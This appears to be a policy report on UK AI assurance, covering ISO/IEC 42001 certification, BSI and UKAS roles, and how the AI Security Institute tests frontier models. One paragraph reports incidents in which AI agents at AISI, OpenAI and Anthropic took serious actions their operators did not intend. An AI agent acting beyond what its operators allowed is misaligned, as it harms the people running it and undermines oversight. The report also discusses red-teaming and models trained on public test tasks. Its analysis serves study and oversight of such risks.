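Companies often follow standards that no law requires. A hospital can write one into a contract, an insurer can ask about it, and a regulator can recommend it in guidance. Certification also helps a small supplier show a new customer that it takes a subject seriously.

Certifiers' interest in ISO/IEC 42001 suggests real demand for certification against it. In 2025 UKAS reported that a first group of seven certification bodies was close to accreditation and that 12 more were pursuing applications. It was observing audits in the UK, the United States, China and India. However, these figures don't show how many companies have been certified, and they provide no information about companies that never applied. Voluntary certification mostly attracts organisations that expect to pass and have customers who care about it, and careless developers have little reason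 to apply.

International standards may also attract the wrong organisations in the supply chain. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. A hospital supplier might therefore work hard to manage a model about which the developer has told it very little.

Voluntary cooperation is least reliable for frontier models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when AISI disagrees with it about a model's safety. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

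Reynolds argues that if Britain imposed duties, developers might withhold their best models, leaving the country less able to study the risks or defend itself. Constantin reported that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

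Byrne has a point, since the leading American developers already sell in the EU, where the AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. But Britain is a much smaller market, so Reynolds's fear is not unreasonable, although it concerns Britain's bargaining power rather than the merits of standards. If a developer would leave rather than accept a legal duty to be tested, its voluntary cooperation probably depends on Britain not asking for anything too inconvenient. Voluntary standards are more likely to work for ordinary business uses of AI, where customers are closer and suppliers are easier to replace.

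### ISO/IEC 42001 from draft to certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 shows both the strengths and the limits of relying on international standards. SC 42 drafted it, with British comments from BSI's national committee, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. It follows the same general structure as older management standards for quality and information security, so a company that already uses one of those can build on its existing procedures.

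A company that adopts the standard first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It then sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and considers how they might affect people. It chooses controls from a list in the standard, or adds its own, and must justify leaving out any on the list. Managers have to monitor whether the arrangements work, carry out internal audits and correct problems.

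If the company wants a certificate, an outside certification body examines its documents, interviews staff and samples its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with regular checks during that time. UKAS accredits certifiers for this standard by assessing them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. UKAS set up a technical advisory committee, brought in AI specialists and watched certifiers audit client companies.

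UKAS announced the first accreditation, for BSI, in January 2026, just over two years after ISO and IEC published the standard. Companies could buy certificates before then, but UKAS had not yet confirmed any certifier's competence in this area.

A certificate would be good evidence that the scan company had a working process for identifying AI risks, that named people were responsible for those risks, and that an auditor had found the process in use. A hospital could reasonably prefer such a supplier to one that had never considered AI risks.

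The hospital would not learn from the certificate how often the software misses disease. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor does not test the model on a fresh set of scans. The company might have measured a high rate of missed diagnoses in older patients, recorded it properly and decided to accept it. It might also have left one of its products outside the scope of the certificate. UKAS went too far when it described the standard as "ensuring that systems are safe, transparent" and consistent with good practice. An audit of management can make those outcomes more likely, but the hospital would still need test results for the particular product, ideally from patients like its own.

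### BSI as drafter, publisher and certifier

BSI helps to draft standards like this one and earns money from selling the text and from certification. It therefore has a commercial reason to favour standards that many companies want to be certified against over free guidance or documents that don't allow certification.

Several safeguards limit the risk. Outside experts write the standards, and an international standard like ISO/IEC 42001 needs broad agreement among countries, so BSI cannot decide its contents alone. A separate company in the group, BSI Assurance UK Ltd, carries out the certification. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to identify threats to their impartiality and bars them from offering consultancy on management systems, because they could then be auditing their own advice. UKAS checks that they meet these requirements. Competition also helps, since the first group of applicants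 included rivals such as LRQA and Intertek.

These safeguards are strongest for individual audits. UKAS's accreditation covers BSI's work as a certifier, not its prices for standards or its choice of which new ones to promote. UKAS and BSI are also now partners in the Hub, which advises companies on AI standards, while the competing certifiers that UKAS accredits are not. That does not make UKAS's assessments unreliable, but the Hub could reduce the appearance of favouritism by listing every accredited certifier whenever it explains ISO/IEC 42001.

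## How the Hub differs from the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies what a particular model can do, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover. Its scientists test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The Hub does no such testing.

### AISI in late 2026

AISI began as a government team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, the UK government's short biography of AISI's chief strategy officer. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) traces the idea to a meeting earlier in 2023, when the heads of the leading AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating. The government renamed it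 the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs.

AISI has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026. The new AI Taskforce, a separate body in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, drives the government's overall AI strategy, according to the UK government's fact sheet on the changes. The two bodies are closely linked. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser at the same time.

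AISI's access to models is less secure than its place in government. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a parliamentary committee found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release. Access later improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

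Three months later the arrangement broke down. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give AISI its new models, and noted that Anthropic had already declined once that month. The White House had asked them to hold the models back until American agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and by 12 October it was testing the latest models.

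This episode complicates the debate about giving AISI legal powers. A British law could require developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not stop the American government from asking them to wait. A repeat would therefore probably delay the British release.

*Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, listed AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for a test. After the incident, it stopped the work, published an investigation and began tightening its controls, including live monitoring of evaluations.

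The AI Security Institute (AISI) is far larger than the Hub. The October 2026 Budget gave it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is over 90 times the £1.3 million in seed funding for the Hub's pilot, though the comparison is rough because the Hub's money covered only six months and AISI's came on top of an existing budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times that of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its staff at more than three times. The Hub relies on its partner organisations' staff.

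AISI is not one of the Hub's partners, and the two probably no longer share a sponsoring department now that DSIT has been abolished. To turn one of its tests into a standard, AISI has to propose it to BSI's committees or another standards body, as any other organisation would.

### Standards, measurement methods and evaluations

A standard sets out what a committee has agreed people should do. A measurement method explains how to get a number and how far to trust it. An evaluation applies tests to one model and reports the results.

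| | Technical standard | Measurement method | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who produces it** | Committees of an SDO, with BSI representing the UK in ISO | Measurement institutes such as NPL, and research laboratories | AISI, the developer or an outside testing firm |
| **How long it takes** | About three years for an international standard | Often years, because other laboratories have to try it | Usually days or weeks for one model |
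| **Who may see it** | Anyone, usually for a fee | Usually anyone, since other laboratories must be able to repeat it | The tester and the developer, who decide how much to publish |
| **What follows from a bad result** | A company may fail to get a certificate or lose a contract | Laboratories that disagree revise the method or report more uncertainty | The developer may fix the model or delay it, but AISI cannot order either |

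In April 2026, for example, AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic initially restricted the model to selected users, including AISI. The institute found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses*. On 15 April two ministers passed the warning on to companies in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), writing that new models were becoming able to find weaknesses in software and write the code to exploit them, work that had previously needed rare expertise.

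No standards committee could have produced a finding and a public warning that quickly. But it was Anthropic that decided to restrict Mythos. If the company had chosen a general release, AISI could have objected and advised ministers, but could not have stopped it.

The measurement problem is to work out what a test result means. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a practice network ten times and it succeeds six times. If the attempts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 26% to 88%. A second laboratory gives the same model better tools and more time, and it succeeds nine times. Ten attempts each are too few to tell whether the second laboratory found a more dangerous way of using the model or was lucky.

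A good method would specify the tools, time limit, number of attempts and definition of success, and require testers to report the uncertainty in their results. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the uncertainty range for the success rate is roughly 50% to 70%. More attempts would narrow the range but cost more money, and a tester who has the model for only a week may not have time for them.

AISI has already made testing more uniform without going through a standards body. It publishes a free software framework called Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use to build and run tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry's usual tool. Testers who use Inspect can still choose different tasks and time limits, so it makes a common method easier to apply but does not supply one.

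A standard could go further and require a developer to measure a model's hacking ability before release, keep the results and name the person who decides whether to proceed. An auditor could check all this. The standard could also set a maximum share of hacking attempts in which a model may succeed, but somebody would have to choose that figure, and testing alone cannot settle it, just as testing alone cannot settle whether the scan company's software is fair. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of agreed definitions of harm and risk thresholds first in its list of gaps.

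### From a test to a certifiable requirement

Several organisations would have to act before a hospital or bank could ask a supplier for a certificate based on a test of its model. Most belong to the AI assurance market, which the government has been trying to develop.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It forecast growth to over £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. Independent firms make up a fairly small part of the market. The rest includes developers and users of AI that check their own systems and have less incentive to find faults.

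The roadmap identified problems with quality, skills and access to information. Buyers find it hard to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. Assessors need to understand both machine learning and auditing, and few people do. Assessors also need information that developers may prefer to keep private. A tester who can only send questions to a model will miss things that someone who has its training records or a version without its safeguards might find.

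Officials considered three ways to ensure the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that assurance firms use, and accrediting the firms. They preferred to start with the professionals, which was sensible because the other two options need settled standards to check against, and AI testing has few. But even qualified assessors will produce unreliable results if their tests are poor.

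NPL's Centre for AI Measurement is meant to work on the tests. It is part of the government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, and it asked for evidence on gaps in AI testing in September 2026, before it opened in November. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, describes the centre's focus as methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, and points out that users need to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in the result and how far it applies elsewhere. To make the hacking test repeatable, the centre would have to show that different laboratories get similar results for the same model, and work out why when they do not. Metrology institutes ordinarily do this kind of work, but AI models, unlike thermometers, get new versions every few months.

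Assessors could come through the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which the government launched in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for IT. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives its aims as building trust in AI and supporting economic growth through responsible adoption. For the hacking test, the consortium would have to define what a competent assessor knows and how to prove it, and get developers and assessors to agree on what information an assessor may see. The second task looks harder because a professional body can examine its members but has no power to make developers share information.

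The last step would fall to UKAS, which accredits testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard covering staff competence, equipment and the validity of methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical national infrastructure, and that UKAS could then approve the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its remit as a research body. But it would also let AISI use its expertise without early access to every new model. AISI's own incident also supports outside inspection, because a laboratory that tests dangerous models needs safe procedures as well as accurate results.

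### Whether the split makes sense

Many people would defend the present arrangement because of speed. Standards bodies can deal with management and ordinary products, while AISI follows the most advanced models, which change too fast for a committee. The figures support this. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models were well ahead of the trend, as Narayan told Parliament. At that rate, the length would grow almost 150-fold during the three years it takes to write an international standard, so a test chosen at the start would be far too easy by the time it was published.

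Dangerous abilities also spread quickly. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a government had waited for a standard before examining Mythos, several newer generations of models would have been released by the time it started.

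The argument from speed is weaker for the parts of testing that do not change with each model. A rule to report the number of attempts, or to say which safeguards were switched off, would be as useful in 2029 as it is now. AISI can draft such advice much faster than ISO. In April 2026 the government planned to publish best practice on evaluating models that July, according to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026). *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reported that AISI issued technical guidance in October on gaps in testing during a model's development. Such guidance could become a standard once other laboratories have used it.

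Combining standards and testing in one organisation would not necessarily help. The American government does roughly this, since CAISI is part of its standards institute. Yet Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of recent models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Differences in funding and staffing probably explain more of this gap than organisational structure does.

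Critics of the split complain instead that AISI's findings bind nobody and that general standards have little to offer on the most capable models. The first point is correct, but developers fix vulnerabilities that AISI reports to them, and ministers act on its advice. Its evidence may also influence the law. Narayan said that AISI would supply evidence as ministers considered changes to cyber security guidance and to a forthcoming statutory code. A code for essential services would mainly bind hospitals, energy companies and similar organisations, but the powers over AI companies that ministers proposed in October could apply to developers if Parliament approves them.

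The summer's incidents support the second part of the complaint. According to Narayan, the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, but existing best practice for running AI agents, with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. So the people running the agents had not followed enough of the existing advice. A better standard would not have helped much unless somebody had made them use it.

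ISO and IEC have a draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming language models, which brings their work closer to AISI's. Benchmarking means scoring models on a fixed set of tasks, and red-teaming means attacking a model as a hostile user might, to find out how it fails. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing and full agreement on a standard may have to wait. A common procedure would make it easier for buyers to compare suppliers' results and would give UKAS something to assess laboratories against.

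AISI's most sensitive tests would be harder to write into such a specification. Laboratories need to know what a test involves to repeat it, but once the tasks are public, developers can train models on them, which makes the scores much less informative. Detailed hacking tasks could also help attackers. Examination boards deal with a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. In the same way, the specification could contain an agreed procedure for everyone, while accredited testers use a private set of tasks that changes regularly.

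The draft is therefore a sign that the technical side of the gap is narrowing, mainly for ordinary products built on language models. It cannot give AISI the right to see a model or the power to stop one. The committees that write such documents would benefit from members who have tested advanced models, and recruiting committee members is part of the Hub's job.
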